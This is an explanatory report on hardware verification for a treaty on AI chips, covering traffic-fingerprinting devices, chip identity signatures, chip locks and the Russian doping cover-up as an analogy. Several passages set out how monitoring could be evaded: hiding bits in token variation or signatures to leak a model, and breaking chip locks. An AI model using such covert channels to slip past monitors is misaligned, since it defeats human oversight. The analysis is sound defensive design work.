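Moritz Kütt and Alexander Glaser proposed in 2019 that inspectors use vintage processors. They built a prototype warhead detector around the 6502, an 8-bit processor from 1975 that was also used in the Apple II home computer. The prototype records a low-resolution gamma spectrum, compares it with a stored template and reports whether the two match.

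Kütt and Glaser's main argument is that nobody had a reason to hide a backdoor in the 6502, because when engineers designed it, nobody expected it to protect nuclear secrets decades later. The chip is also easy to examine because it has only a few thousand transistors, compared with 80 billion in an H100, and they are large enough to see under an ordinary optical microscope.

An old processor's age is better evidence that its design is free of tampering than that a particular chip is. Inspectors would have to buy old processors from surplus stocks, where recyclers and remarkers also trade. A state could make a new chip with old markings and an extra circuit, though it would struggle to hide that circuit at this scale. The instrument's other parts matter too, since a modern memory chip beside a 6502 would reintroduce the risk of tampering.

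Old processors are fast enough for some treaty tasks. A 6502 could read an ECID and look it up in a list. It would probably take minutes to check a chip's digital signature, which is tolerable for a sample of 25 chips. But a 6502 could not monitor a data centre's network, because a single 100-gigabit link carries 12.5 billion bytes a second. At one million cycles a second, the processor would have to handle 12,500 bytes in every cycle.

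### Instruments without a shared trusted processor

The newest designs aim for modern speeds by not relying on any processor that both sides trust. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) describes a device that sits on the links between a data centre and the outside world and gives the verifier a cryptographic fingerprint of all the traffic. The verifier can later pick a fingerprint and require the operator to submit the original data to a secure facility, which checks that the data match the fingerprint and the work the operator declared, without showing the data to the verifier.

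The key component is a passive optical splitter, a piece of glass fibre that divides a beam of light between two branches. It contains no software or circuits for anyone to corrupt. A splitter gives the host state a copy of the fingerprints sent to the verifier, so it can recompute them and confirm that nothing else went out. Optical isolators let the light travel only one way, which prevents the host state from interfering with the verifier's branch. Each side does its calculations on its own processors and checks the other's using the data it receives over the fibre.

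The device also has to stop the host state from hiding messages in the traffic. An operator could encode information in packet fields that hold arbitrary values, such as port numbers. The device overwrites these fields with random numbers, and it releases packets on a fixed schedule so that their timing carries little information.

Those random numbers must not come from one side alone, because that side could use them as a code. The two sides therefore generate them together. Each commits to a secret string of bits before either reveals its string, and the device combines the two, writing 1 where they differ and 0 where they agree. If the host state chose 1011 and the verifier 0110, the result is 1101. As long as one side chooses at random, the other cannot steer the result, because it has to commit before seeing the random string. The two sides could use the same procedure to decide which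 readers to dismantle or which site to visit.

The same principle could make the ECID reader acceptable. If both sides tapped the cable between the reader and the chip, each could record every command and reply on its own computer. The host state would see whether the verifier had requested anything except the ECID, and the verifier would see the chip's actual reply. The taps would not reveal a duplicate ECID written by the fab, because the chip itself would send the duplicate.

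Cankaya and colleagues have not built the device. They expect a demonstration to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months, and they want specialists to attack the design. They estimate that a large leak would remain. An AI model's output varies slightly for technical reasons, and an operator could use that variation to hide about 0.1 bits of information in each token (a word or part of a word). In the worst case, a data centre with 200,000 chips, each producing 2,000 tokens a second, could leak 40 megabits a second, enough to copy a one-terabyte model in under three days. Software that produces exactly repeatable outputs could largely prevent this. Faked hardware failures would leak only about a thousand bits a day.

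The design does not cover undeclared chips at other sites. At the declared site, it assumes that data can leave the building only through the monitored links, although an operator might also send data by radio or through the power lines. Someone has to watch for this and for workers who carry out storage drives, so the device still depends on inspectors whom the host state can refuse, delay or recruit.

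## What does the Russian doping case show about state control of laboratories, records and staff?

Between 2011 and 2015, the Russian state influenced a Moscow laboratory that tested athletes for banned drugs, along with its records and staff. The laboratory was accredited by the World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA), which sets the rules for drug testing in sport. In May 2016, the laboratory's former director, Grigory Rodchenkov, described the cheating to American journalists, and WADA appointed a Canadian law professor, Richard McLaren, to investigate. *The Independent Person Report* (McLaren, 2016) concluded that Russia's sports ministry had directed the scheme with help from the Federal Security Service (FSB), the successor to the KGB.

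Drug testing has much in common with chip inspection. An official divides an athlete's urine between two bottles, A and B, which carry a number instead of a name and have caps meant to reveal tampering. The laboratory tests the A sample and keeps the B sample in case the result needs checking. It records its work in its own database, the Laboratory Information Management System (LIMS), and reports the result to ADAMS, an international database run by WADA. The bottle number works like a chip's identifier, LIMS like a local registry, and ADAMS like a foreign one.

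### How positive results disappeared

When a first test suggested a banned drug, the Moscow staff stopped work on the sample and sent its number to a go-between at the sports ministry or one of its agencies. The go-between got the athlete's name from RUSADA, Russia's national anti-doping agency, and passed it to the deputy sports minister. He replied "quarantine" if the laboratory should complete the analysis as usual, or "save" if it should report the sample to ADAMS as negative and change the LIMS to match. According to McLaren, nobody looking at either database afterward would have known that the entry was false.

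McLaren's team found 643 positive first tests that went through this system between 2012 and 2015, which he calls a minimum because he lacked full access to Russian records. The ministry gave orders on 577 of them. More than half of the Russian athletes were "saved", while 88% of the foreigners went into "quarantine". In ADAMS, 89% of the positive first tests appeared as negative. Some of those entries may have been honest, since further analysis does not always confirm a first test and some athletes have medical permission to take a drug.

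ADAMS, WADA's database, was outside Russia's control, but it stored whatever result Moscow sent. A verifier who keeps a chip registry abroad but fills it from the host state's declarations would have the same problem. The bottle numbers also failed to protect the process, because they hid the athletes' names from the laboratory only as long as RUSADA kept the names to itself.

The staff had little choice about taking part. Witnesses told McLaren they would have lost their jobs for refusing. Rodchenkov said that when he became director he signed a document making him an FSB agent with a code name, and that he reported to a superior there. McLaren rejected the idea that a few employees had acted for their own profit. He thought the system was designed so that the ministry could blame the laboratory if anyone found out. A host state could blame a factory manager for surplus chips in the same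 way.

### Exchanging sealed samples at Sochi

Russia hosted the Winter Olympics at Sochi in February 2014. Foreign scientists worked in the Olympic laboratory, so the Russian staff could not just enter false results. Instead, they swapped the urine before anyone tested it.

Selected athletes had supplied clean urine in advance, and the FSB kept it in a freezer in a building next to the laboratory. After giving a sample at the Games, an athlete sent the bottle number to an official, who passed it to Rodchenkov. At night, a staff member handed the athlete's bottles through a hole in the wall from the secure area to an unsecured room. An FSB officer took the B bottles away and brought them back open. Rodchenkov's team replaced the contents with the clean urine, adding salt or water so that its density matched the figure recorded at collection. The bottles were back in place by morning, and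 no Russian athlete tested positive at Sochi.

The FSB officer had a pass to the building as an employee of a maintenance contractor. According to Rodchenkov, the FSB also watched one of WADA's observers so it could warn the team if he visited the laboratory at night.

The foreign scientists therefore did not prevent the cheating, but they made it much harder. In Moscow, cheating had taken only an instruction from the ministry and a change in a database. In Sochi, it took a hole in a wall, a freezer full of urine and several people working through the night, and it left marks on objects that later went abroad. Foreign staff in a chip factory might have a similar effect, though the Sochi case suggests that they would have to be there around the clock and know what was on the other side of the walls.

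The FSB opened bottles again in December 2014, after a German television documentary about doping in Russian athletics. WADA wrote to the Moscow laboratory on 7 December to say it would collect the stored samples, and its officials arrived ten days later. The laboratory used the time to destroy older samples. McLaren gives two figures for the number destroyed, about 8,000 and 1,417, and does not reconcile them. The samples the laboratory had to keep included 37 that it had falsely reported as negative. The staff had no time to obtain clean urine from those athletes, so they refilled bottles with whatever suitable urine was in storage.

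### Marks, salt and DNA

McLaren's main witness had run much of the operation himself, so his account needed independent evidence to support it. The bottles could provide this because they had left Russia and were in storage in Lausanne. McLaren had a selection sent to London for examination.

| Origin of the samples | What the experts examined | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sochi | Inside of the B bottle's cap | 11, picked at random from 95 under suspicion | Marks on all 11 |
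| Sochi | Salt in the A sample | 40, of which 8 picked at random | 6 far above what a healthy body produces |
| Moscow, late 2014 | Inside of the B bottle's cap | 13 | Marks on 12 |
| Moscow, late 2014 | DNA in the urine | 26 | 3 mismatches |

The unmarked Moscow bottle served as a check on the method. Rodchenkov had said that one of the 13 bottles had never been opened. The expert did not know which one it was, and he found marks on every bottle except that one. This is useful support, but somebody who knew that exactly one bottle was unopened would have had a one in 13 chance of guessing it. McLaren mentions no such control for the Sochi caps. He also drew the 11 Sochi bottles from samples already under suspicion, so the Sochi result does not show how common the exchanges were.

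Salt levels could reveal only the clumsier swaps, because many samples would have needed just a little salt, or water instead. DNA was of little use for Sochi, because the athletes had mostly supplied their own clean urine. One athlete's three Sochi samples had matching DNA, but a fourth, taken in Moscow later that year, came from somebody else. Another bottle from Moscow contained urine from two different women. The people who swapped the Moscow samples had ten days' warning, which may explain these mistakes.

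In December 2016, McLaren reported further results in *WADA investigation of Sochi allegations*. Of the 44 samples examined, those from twelve medal winners had marks inside the bottle caps, and three of these athletes' samples also had impossible salt readings. Samples from two female ice hockey players contained male DNA. According to the Russian state news agency TASS, the second report concluded that the scheme could have involved more than 1,000 Russian athletes.

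In a legal analysis of McLaren's first report, Ponkin (2016) objected to its use of newspapers, television and e-mails as sources. McLaren had only 57 days to produce it, and he interviewed nobody living in Russia because witnesses there had been afraid to speak to an earlier inquiry. These are fair objections to parts of the account, but they do not explain the marks, the salt or the DNA.

The International Olympic Committee (IOC) relied on its own specialists as well as McLaren's experts. Its decision on one athlete cites IOC specialists on marks, salt and DNA (IOC, 2017). The IOC also re-analysed all 63 blood samples that Russian athletes had given at Sochi, and every one was negative. This is probably weak evidence of innocence, because laboratories look for steroids, the drugs Rodchenkov described, mainly in urine.

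### Two copies of one database

McLaren also wanted the Moscow laboratory's computer records, but Russia's Investigative Committee, which handles serious crimes, had sealed the laboratory. In October 2017, a whistleblower gave WADA a copy of the laboratory's LIMS data covering January 2012 to August 2015. The data contained positive first tests that the laboratory had never followed up or reported in ADAMS.

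WADA wanted the original data and the stored samples because a positive first test does not prove doping. It made access to them a condition for readmitting RUSADA, which it had suspended in November 2015. Russia at first refused to release the samples, saying they were evidence in a criminal case. WADA readmitted RUSADA in September 2018 on condition that the data arrived by the end of the year. Its team travelled to Moscow on 17 December and came back without the data. In January 2019, the team gained entry and spent a week copying more than 23 terabytes of data.

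WADA's forensic experts found that the data had changed shortly before WADA's team copied them, which RUSADA disputed. The case went to the Court of Arbitration for Sport in Lausanne, and *World Anti-Doping Agency v. Russian Anti-Doping Agency* (2020) describes "deliberate, sophisticated and brazen" alterations. On 17 December 2018, the day WADA's team travelled to Moscow, somebody set the system's clock back to 2015, deleted at least 450 backups and overwrote the empty disk space so that nobody could recover what had been there. Another 19,982 files and folders disappeared in the first nine days of January 2019. On 8 January, an older version of the database replaced the current one, again with the clock set back to 2015. Whoever did this then tried to restore the correct date but swapped the day and month, entering 1 August. Changes to a second server followed on 16 January, while WADA's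 team was still copying.

The experts also compared the 2019 data with the whistleblower's copy. Three internal staff messages differed between the two, ten appeared only in the 2019 version, and 25 were missing from it. In one original message, from July 2013, an employee tells a colleague that he will soon be handing something over. In the 2019 version, the colleague writes to Rodchenkov, the former director, about making clean samples look dirty so that athletes would pay them. The new messages made Rodchenkov and the colleague look like extortionists. The missing ones included evidence against the employee, who had testified against Rodchenkov in other cases.

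RUSADA's expert argued that nobody could verify the whistleblower's copy. The objection was reasonable, since WADA had withheld some of its files to protect the source. But the panel found enough evidence of tampering without the copy. Fragments of deleted files on the Moscow system still held the original text of the three altered messages. The altered messages were also out of sequence, with numbers that no longer matched their dates. When WADA's lawyer asked how, even in theory, false text could have reached the deleted files, RUSADA's expert first suggested that the whistleblower had planted it, then said he had no explanation.

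RUSADA did not deny that the laboratory's system administrator had made the deletions and clock changes, but said they were routine maintenance and had not affected any test results. Russian experts said the 450 backups were deleted to free disk space, but about 93% of the disk was already free. A report by the Russian security company Kaspersky, which RUSADA itself submitted, found no sign of the instability that the administrator said he had been fixing. The administrator was reportedly ill with pneumonia during the hearing, so WADA's lawyers could not question him, and the panel gave his written statement very little weight.

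The whistleblower's copy still mattered because it showed WADA that there were hidden positives to look for and confirmed the added and deleted messages that the Moscow fragments did not cover. The panel could decide the central question without it only because whoever erased the data left some behind. The evidence is gone where the deletions succeeded. The deletions affected thousands of samples, including 298 cases that WADA had singled out for investigation, and the panel concluded that nobody will ever know how many people escaped detection.

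### Denials, penalties and appeals

RUSADA (2021) called the ruling "flawed and one-sided" and complained that it was being punished over data it had never been able to access. WADA had not accused RUSADA of changing the data. WADA (2021) attributes the manipulation to "the Russian authorities", and the panel noted that the Investigative Committee controlled the laboratory at the time. The panel still held RUSADA responsible, because otherwise a country could escape all consequences by having its government interfere and its anti-doping agency plead innocence. A chip treaty could likewise make the host state responsible for tampering at its factories or in its registry, whoever ordered it.

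The head of RUSADA seems to have agreed with WADA about the data. In a September 2019 letter that the panel quotes, he wrote "we were betrayed" and asked why anyone would change the database to protect fallen athletes. RUSADA's founders, the Russian Olympic and Paralympic committees, dismissed him in August 2020 over alleged financial irregularities, which he denied.

WADA had asked for four years of restrictions, including a ban on the Russian flag at major events. The Court of Arbitration for Sport (2020) imposed two years, and Cyclingnews' *CAS slams Russia doping scheme as 'cover up of cover-up'* reports that the restrictions did not cover the 2024 Paris Olympics. In January 2021, RUSADA said it disagreed with the findings but would not challenge the ruling. Athletes with no link to the affair could compete as neutrals, which was fair to them but also weakened the penalty for the state.

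After Sochi, the IOC disqualified dozens of Russians based on evidence of exchanged samples. In February 2018, the Court of Arbitration for Sport ruled on 39 appeals and upheld 28 in full because there was not enough evidence against the athletes. In the other 11, it confirmed that the athlete had broken the rules but reduced the lifetime Olympic ban to exclusion from the 2018 Games. *Alexander Legkov vs IOC*, its ruling on a cross-country skier's appeal, considers the scratch marks, salt, DNA, a list of protected athletes and McLaren's reports separately. A scratch inside a bottle cap shows that somebody opened the bottle, but not that the athlete took a drug or knew about the exchange.

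The court said it was not declaring the 28 athletes innocent, and the appeals do not contradict the evidence that the scheme existed. If a treaty required proof only that the state had broken the rules, a verifier would have to prove less than the IOC did. If the penalty fell on a particular company or official, the verifier would face the standard of proof used in the athletes' cases. A treaty that let the verifier confiscate particular chips might also require it to show that those chips were undeclared, which is much harder than showing that the registry was false.

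### How far the comparison with chips goes

Russia had to destroy, replace or lie about urine samples because they contained evidence of doping, whereas examining an unaltered surplus chip would reveal no evidence of an offence.

The doping case is a much closer comparison if inspectors put seals on chips, servers or instruments. The bottles at Sochi had tamper-evident caps, but the marks of tampering inside them were invisible to an untrained eye. They became evidence when an expert examined the caps under a microscope in a foreign laboratory that Russia did not control. A verifier should therefore take some of its seals home for examination rather than rely on an inspector's glance at the site.

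The verifier could also keep a few chips from each batch abroad. Samples from the 2012 London Olympics were stored outside Russia, and re-testing with newer methods found traces of an old steroid in samples from eight Russian athletes. Microscopes and software for examining chips are also improving, so a hardware Trojan that escapes detection today might be visible in a stored chip ten years later. Storage would not help the verifier find chips it never received.

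Athletes also have to compete abroad, where other countries' laboratories can test them, whereas the host state can keep its surplus chips at home. In the doping scheme, the laboratory, the go-between, RUSADA and the ministry had to communicate about each sample, and McLaren's team could review hundreds of their e-mails. But the host state needs only one instruction to leave 10,000 chips off a list.

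Both schemes depend on people keeping quiet, and the Russian case suggests they may do so for longer than the illustrative leak rate of 0.5% per person per year implies. About four and a half years passed between the start of the laboratory's scheme and Rodchenkov's public account of it. At that rate, 200 people would have been very unlikely to stay silent for so long, although the number who knew is unclear. Some people had spoken earlier about doping in athletics, but the laboratory went on falsifying results until August 2015, even while WADA's first commission was investigating. Rodchenkov spoke only after he had lost his post and moved to the United States. A treaty can protect and reward people like him, but it cannot guarantee that someone in his position will defect.

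## Do keys held by foreign parties protect chip identities?

Investigators could use the Sochi bottles to challenge Russia's account because the bottles were in Switzerland, out of the state's reach. A chip treaty could use cryptographic keys held abroad in a similar way. If every valid chip identity needed a signature from a foreign party, the host state could not issue an extra identity by itself, even if it controlled the factory, registry and laboratories. Engineers at Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, spent nearly two decades on a version of this problem because they wanted to put sensors on the territory of a state they expected to cheat.

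### Two signatures on one record

Verifying a ban on nuclear tests requires seismic sensors near the places where the other side might test. Anderson (2020), in *Nuclear Command and Control*, describes a design that puts the sensors in a steel tube in a drill hole and fills the hole with concrete, so that the sensors would probably detect any tampering. But their data cross the host's territory on the way out, so the host could replace the record of an explosion with the record of a quiet day.

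A digital signature on each record could expose the swap, depending on who knows the signing key. If the monitor knows it, the monitor could fake a record of an explosion and accuse the host. If the host knows it, the host could sign a false record, or disown a true one by claiming that an official had defected with the key. According to Anderson, the sensor package therefore had to generate its own keys after both sides had sealed it. Both sides would still have to trust whoever built the package.

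Gustavus Simmons, who led Sandia's work on cryptography, found a design in which each party has to trust only the part it contributed. Simmons (1988), *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy*, links two or more separate authentication channels, one from each party. In the simplest version, the sensor produces an unencrypted reading that everybody may read. A module from the monitor and a module from the host each sign the reading with a key known only to the party that supplied the module. A record counts only if both signatures are valid. The host cannot alter a reading to hide an explosion, and the monitor cannot invent one, because neither can produce the other's signature.

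Other states can add their own signatures. If five parties sign each record, four of them colluding still could not forge one without detection. A party also cannot spoil the evidence by publishing its key, since each of the others can still rely on its own signature. An outside arbiter can settle a dispute, because a forgery would have needed the help of both the accuser and the accused.

Simmons called this a complete technical solution, but he assumed that the sensor system existed and that the parties could cheat only by manipulating its data. That was fair for a seismometer, because an explosion shakes the ground whether or not the host wants it recorded. But in a chip factory, the host state decides which chips the signers hear about.

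### Messages hidden in a signature

A signature can carry a hidden message, so the host has to worry about the signature as well as the reading. Simmons discovered this in the 1970s, when the United States was considering a plan to protect its land-based missiles by moving them at random among many more silos. In Anderson's account, there were to be 100 missiles and 1,000 silos. A Soviet sensor in each silo would detect whether a missile was there, sign that single bit and send it to Moscow through an American station. The Soviet Union could then check that there were no more than 100 missiles without learning which silos held them.

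Ten extra bits hidden in each signature would have ruined the plan, because ten bits are enough to identify one of 1,024 silos. Cryptographers call this way of hiding data a subliminal channel. According to ScienceBlogs' *The mystery of the faulty disarmament protocol* (2018), experts had already approved the protocol when it reached Simmons, and the National Security Agency thought the flaw would be easy to prevent in practice. The flaw is hard to reconstruct because Simmons never published a detailed description. One reader of the blog also doubts Simmons's statement that the plan concerned Minuteman missiles. The United States never used the scheme, and Simmons said cost was the reason.

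Anderson explains the principle with the Digital Signature Algorithm (DSA), a later standard. To sign a message, the signer picks a fresh random number k and computes two numbers, r and s:

r = (g^k mod p) mod q

s = k⁻¹(h + xr) mod q

Here p, q and g are public constants, h is a fingerprint of the message, and x is the signer's private key. Every k gives a valid signature, so the signer can try values of k until ten agreed bits of r encode the silo's number. That takes about 1,000 attempts on average, which is trivial for a computer. The American station would receive a valid signature with nothing unusual about it.

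An accomplice who also knows the private key can receive much more. The signer can use the message as k, and the accomplice can recover it by rearranging the second equation to k = s⁻¹(h + xr) mod q. With current key sizes, each signature can carry up to about 256 bits.

The same trick would threaten an AI company if a foreign party supplied the circuit that signs its chips' replies. If 100,000 chips each answered a location check once a minute, hiding ten bits in each reply would leak a one-terabyte model in about 15 years, and hiding 256 bits would leak it in about seven months.

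Anderson's remedy is a signature scheme that uses no random number, such as RSA. Each message then has only one valid signature, so the signer can't hide information in its choice of signature, and the host can check the signature with the public key before releasing it. The signer could still send a signal by answering late or not at all, so the fixed schedule in the design by Cankaya and colleagues is useful.

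Slides from Los Alamos, another American weapons laboratory, show why hosts care about such small leaks. The host must be totally confident that the equipment leaks no information, while the monitor needs only "appropriate" confidence that the data are genuine. *Novel Authentication of Monitoring Data* (2014) describes a later device, the Red Box, that gives the host more control over what leaves. It combines secret and public keys so that the host can review the data and redact some of them while the monitor remains confident that the rest are authentic.

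### A chip identity with two signatures

A treaty could give each chip the equivalent of Simmons's doubly signed record. After packaging, the chip generates its own key pair, and the manufacturer certifies the public key together with the ECID. A signing office outside the host state then checks that it has not seen the key or the ECID before, signs the certificate and adds the chip to that year's count. When the count reaches 100,000, the office stops signing until the next year. An inspector accepts a chip only if both signatures are valid and the chip passes the usual challenge.

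The host state can then have no more than 100,000 valid identities a year, whatever it does to its factory or registry. An inspector who finds one of the 10,000 surplus chips needs only the foreign office's public key, not the host state's database, to recognise it on the spot. The manufacturer's signature protects the host state, because without it the foreign office could invent a chip and accuse the state of hiding it. If the office published a log of its signatures, other states could check its count.

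But the surplus chips would still work without certificates, which nobody in a secret data centre would check. The cap on identities makes a surplus chip easier to recognise, but it does not help an inspector find one. The cap is more useful if the surplus has to pass through honest parties, for example because the state wants to export the chips or install them at a declared site.

The cap also fails if the factory copies private keys, because every surplus chip could then present two valid signatures. The signing office would not notice, because it would have signed each public key only once.

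The office also can't tell from a file whether a public key belongs to a real chip. The host state could generate 10,000 key pairs on an ordinary computer, get the public halves signed as chip keys, and send 10,000 real chips to a secret site. Software would answer the remote checks for the nonexistent chips. Inspectors could catch this fraud fairly easily in person, since one declared chip in ten would not exist. The verifier could prevent it by having staff watch each chip generate its key.

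Those staff could also help protect the private key if the manufacturer has made the chip's random numbers predictable. The chip picks a secret number a and gives the staff only g^a mod p. The staff then pick a random number b and enter it into the chip at a station that the host state cannot observe. The chip uses a + b as its private key, and the staff check that its public key equals g^a × g^b mod p. A manufacturer that could predict a would still not know b, and the staff never learn a, so neither knows the private key.

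The chip would also have to avoid signature schemes like DSA, because anybody who can predict k can solve the equation for s to get the private key x from a single signature. Schemes with only one valid signature per message avoid both this problem and the subliminal channel. The manufacturer could then get the key only by altering the circuit.

### Chips that stay locked until somebody abroad unlocks them

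The obvious way to stop unsigned chips from computing is to make chips that cannot compute without permission. Researchers developed such locks for chip designers who did not trust their fabs. In 2008, Jarrod Roy, Farinaz Koushanfar and Igor Markov proposed one called EPIC, short for "ending piracy of integrated circuits".

Under EPIC, the designer inserts extra gates into some of the chip's internal wires and links each gate to one bit of an unlocking key. A wrong bit inverts the signal, so a chip with the wrong key produces wrong results. The chip generates its own key pair when it is first switched on, and the fab sends the public key to the designer. The designer encrypts the unlocking key so that only this chip can read it, signs the message and sends it back. A fab that had secretly made 10,000 extra chips would have to request 10,000 extra messages, and the designer could count the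 requests.

Under a treaty, the foreign signing office could unlock 100,000 chips a year in place of the designer. Any chips made beyond that number would be unusable as well as unsigned. That would be much stronger than a cap on identities alone, so the quality of the lock matters a great deal.

In 2015, Pramod Subramanyan, Sayak Ray and Sharad Malik of Princeton University showed that the existing locks were weak. Their attack requires the layout of the locked chip, which a fab has, and one unlocked chip. A program searches for an input on which candidate keys would give different outputs. The attacker tries that input on the unlocked chip and discards every key that would have given the wrong output. These steps repeat until the remaining keys all behave the same way. The researchers tested the attack on 441 circuits locked with six published methods and recovered a working key for 418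 (95%).

A long key gives little protection, because one test can eliminate a huge number of keys. If each test eliminated half the remaining keys, 64 tests would be enough for a 64-bit key. Designers responded with locks that let each test rule out only one key, which pushes the number of tests towards 2⁶⁴. With these locks, however, a wrong key spoils only a tiny fraction of the chip's outputs. That may not stop anyone from training an AI model, since neural networks tolerate occasional arithmetic errors.

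Later research has mostly continued this exchange. Designers combine both kinds of lock, and attackers settle for an almost correct key or find the added circuit and cut it out. In 2020, researchers at the University of Florida argued that a well-equipped laboratory could read the key from an unlocked chip by shining light on it and measuring the reflection, however strong the lock was. No lock is generally accepted as secure against an attacker with both the layout and a working chip. The host state would have the layout in its own fab and 100,000 unlocked chips to experiment on.

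The lock may resist solvers of this kind because they have trouble with circuits that multiply, and AI chips consist largely of multipliers. But an AI chip contains thousands of copies of the same few circuits, and a fab that recognised them could simply replace them with unlocked versions. A state could give skilled engineers the time they would need to do this.

A state that controls the design could leave the lock out of some chips instead of breaking it. Its designer could draw two versions of the chip, one with the lock for the 100,000 declared chips and one without it for the 10,000 undeclared chips. The second version would need its own masks, which probably cost tens of millions of dollars for an advanced process, but the undeclared chips would be worth $300 million. Inspectors could image any number of declared chips and find the lock in every one, but this would not tell them anything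 about the undeclared chips.

The designer could avoid paying for extra masks by giving every copy of the chip a secret second way to be unlocked. This is riskier, because the chips that inspectors sample would also have it, so a careful state would probably pay for the masks.

EPIC therefore protects well only when the designer and the fab have opposing interests, which is roughly the situation its inventors had in mind. A foreign designer that orders chips from a fab in the host state can make the fab's task much harder by including the lock. If the host state buys finished chips abroad, it controls neither the fab nor the design, and the foreign manufacturer can decide what to build in.

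### How many key holders?

If a single foreign office signs for the chips, the host state could bribe or threaten its staff, and the office's own government could order it to stop signing, which would halt the host state's legitimate production. Quorum signing spreads the key among several holders, and a signature is valid only if a set number of them take part.

The idea goes back to secret sharing, which Anderson explains in geometrical terms. Suppose the secret is 7, the height at which the line y = 7 + 3x crosses the vertical axis. One holder receives the point at x = 1, where y is 10, another the point at x = 2, where y is 13, and a third the point at x = 3, where y is 16. Any two holders can draw the line and find the 7, but infinitely many lines pass through any single point. To require three holders, the dealer uses a curve or a plane instead of a line.

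Some shares can carry more weight than others. In Anderson's military example, any two ministers, three generals, or a minister and two generals can recover a firing code. A treaty could give heavier shares to the states with the most at stake.

Threshold signatures use the same mathematics, but the holders sign together without ever assembling the key, because whoever assembled it could keep it. The holders also have to generate the shares jointly, since a single dealer would know the whole key. A treaty could avoid both problems by giving each holder its own key and requiring, say, three valid signatures out of five. The certificates would be longer, but everyone could see who had signed.

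In a k-of-n scheme, forging a signature takes k cooperating holders, and blocking one takes n − k + 1 refusals. In a 3-of-5 scheme, both numbers are three. The table compares the 3-of-5 scheme with two alternatives, assuming that all the holders are outside the host state. The last two columns are based on a 10% chance that the host state wins over any given holder, and a separate 10% chance that any given holder is unable or unwilling to sign.

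| Scheme | Holders needed to forge | Holders needed to block | Chance that the host state can forge | Chance that legitimate signing stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-of-2 | 2 | 1 | 1% | 19% |
| 3-of-5 | 3 | 3 | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 4-of-5 | 4 | 2 | 0.05% | 8% |

The 3-of-5 scheme is about as hard to forge as 2-of-2 and far harder to block. The 4-of-5 scheme is much harder to forge, but two holders who dislike the host state can stop its production. Simmons's design requires every party to sign. That suits a seismic record, where a missing signature is itself suspicious, but at a chip factory it would let any one party stop production.

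These percentages assume that the holders decide independently, which states rarely do. If two of the five holders are close allies of the host state and will sign whatever it wants, it needs only one of the other three in a 3-of-5 scheme. At 10% each, the chance of getting at least one is 27%. In a 4-of-5 scheme it needs two of the three, and the chance falls to about 3%.

Splitting a key between two holders gives little protection against an authority that controls both. The Clipper chip, which the US government proposed in 1993, was meant to encrypt telephone calls while allowing the police to listen in with a warrant. The government would have split each chip's key into two halves, keeping one at the National Institute of Standards and Technology and the other at a part of the Treasury. This was a 2-of-2 scheme, but both agencies answered to the same president, so domestic critics and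 foreign buyers had good reason to treat them as a single holder.

Even an independent quorum signs only what it is sent. If the factory copies the chips' private keys, five honest offices will still sign the matching public keys, just as one would. Adding key holders protects the foreign signature against pressure and refusal, but it doesn't solve the problems inside the factory.

### Rules that a group of states can sign

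Quorums could also decide what a chip is allowed to do. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes adding a second processor, the guarantee processor, between an AI chip and everything it connects to. Both would sit inside the tamper-sensing enclosure of flexHEG, the security system that Ansari also describes. The guarantee processor could prove facts about the chip's work, such as that a training run stayed below a limit, without revealing the details. It could also enforce rules, and anyone from the chip's owner up to "a quorum of states" could have the right to set them.

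The proposal gives the foreign signature a continuing role. The guarantee processor might block the chip unless it installed a signed update every three months. States could also configure the chips so that a large new training run needed approval from several governments. A chip that missed its updates would be of little use in a secret data centre. This solves the problem of unsigned chips that keep computing, but only for chips that have a guarantee processor.

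*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025), a companion paper, discusses the voting rules. It considers consensus among a set of approvers, with supermajorities as an alternative, and ways to extend an expiring update when the approvers disagree. It also proposes a baseline set of rules as a fallback and a kind of bill of rights. All of this is still at the design stage, and the papers say that early versions may have to compromise on security.

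Aarne and Petrie suggest using two guarantee processors if states cannot agree on who should build one. Two rival blocs would each design and make a processor to the same specification, and the device would lock itself if the processors' outputs differed. This is close to Simmons's arrangement, since each bloc would rely on its own processor. Other countries could trust the device as long as they believed the blocs were not colluding. The extra hardware might raise the cost of the security features from 5% to 10% of the device's price.

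Requiring two processors to agree also creates a 2-of-2 scheme, so either bloc could stop the other's chips by designing its processor to disagree at a chosen moment. The blocs might instead build protective enclosures for each other's chips. Each would then have a reason to build enclosures that the other could not open. Aarne and Petrie reject having the blocs build each other's guarantee processors, because a bloc could hide a flaw in the licensing function and use it to restrict its rival.

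One proposal would protect the production of guarantee processors with inspectors from each major bloc, tests by outsiders, and detailed examination of perhaps one finished device in a thousand. If an attacker slipped 1,000 altered devices into production, such a sample would have a 63% chance of including at least one. With 10,000, the chance would be over 99.99%. But these figures apply only to devices subject to sampling, which would not include a surplus chip that never had a guarantee processor.

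Aarne and Petrie accept that the system would not stop a country with its own chip production from making chips without flexHEG. To detect this, they rely on registering fabs and manufacturing equipment, random inspections of production lines, and national intelligence agencies. They also mention locking some of the machines that make guarantee processors, so that a representative of an international body would have to authorise any other design.

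This last suggestion moves the foreign key from the chip to the factory. The host state can omit a lock from chips it designs, but not easily from a machine it has to import. A lock on a lithography machine might limit how many wafers the machine exposes, or for which designs. The lock would share some of the weaknesses of locked chips, because the state would have the machine on its territory for years. It also would not restrict machines the state built itself.

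### Would a state accept foreign keys in its chips?

The features that make a foreign key useful to the verifier also give the host state reasons to refuse it. An office that only signs identities can delay new chips but cannot affect those already in use. A party that can withhold an unlocking message has similar power, but its refusal would do more harm. A quorum that must renew each chip's permission every three months could shut down the host state's data centres in a crisis by withholding renewal.

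China raised this kind of objection in 2025. Nvidia had designed the H20, a chip with reduced performance, for the Chinese market to comply with American export rules. The American government stopped its sale in April and relented in July. On 31 July, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoor risks in the chip and to supply documents. The regulator cited calls by American lawmakers for tracking functions in exported chips, as well as American experts who had said that Nvidia's technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely was mature.

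Nvidia replied that its chips had no backdoors that would let anyone access or control them remotely. A few days later, its chief security officer, David Reber, published a longer argument against building in backdoors or kill switches, calling them a gift to hackers and hostile actors. He cited the Clipper chip as a warning. He also rejected the comparison with the features that let owners find or wipe their phones remotely, because those are optional software under the user's control.

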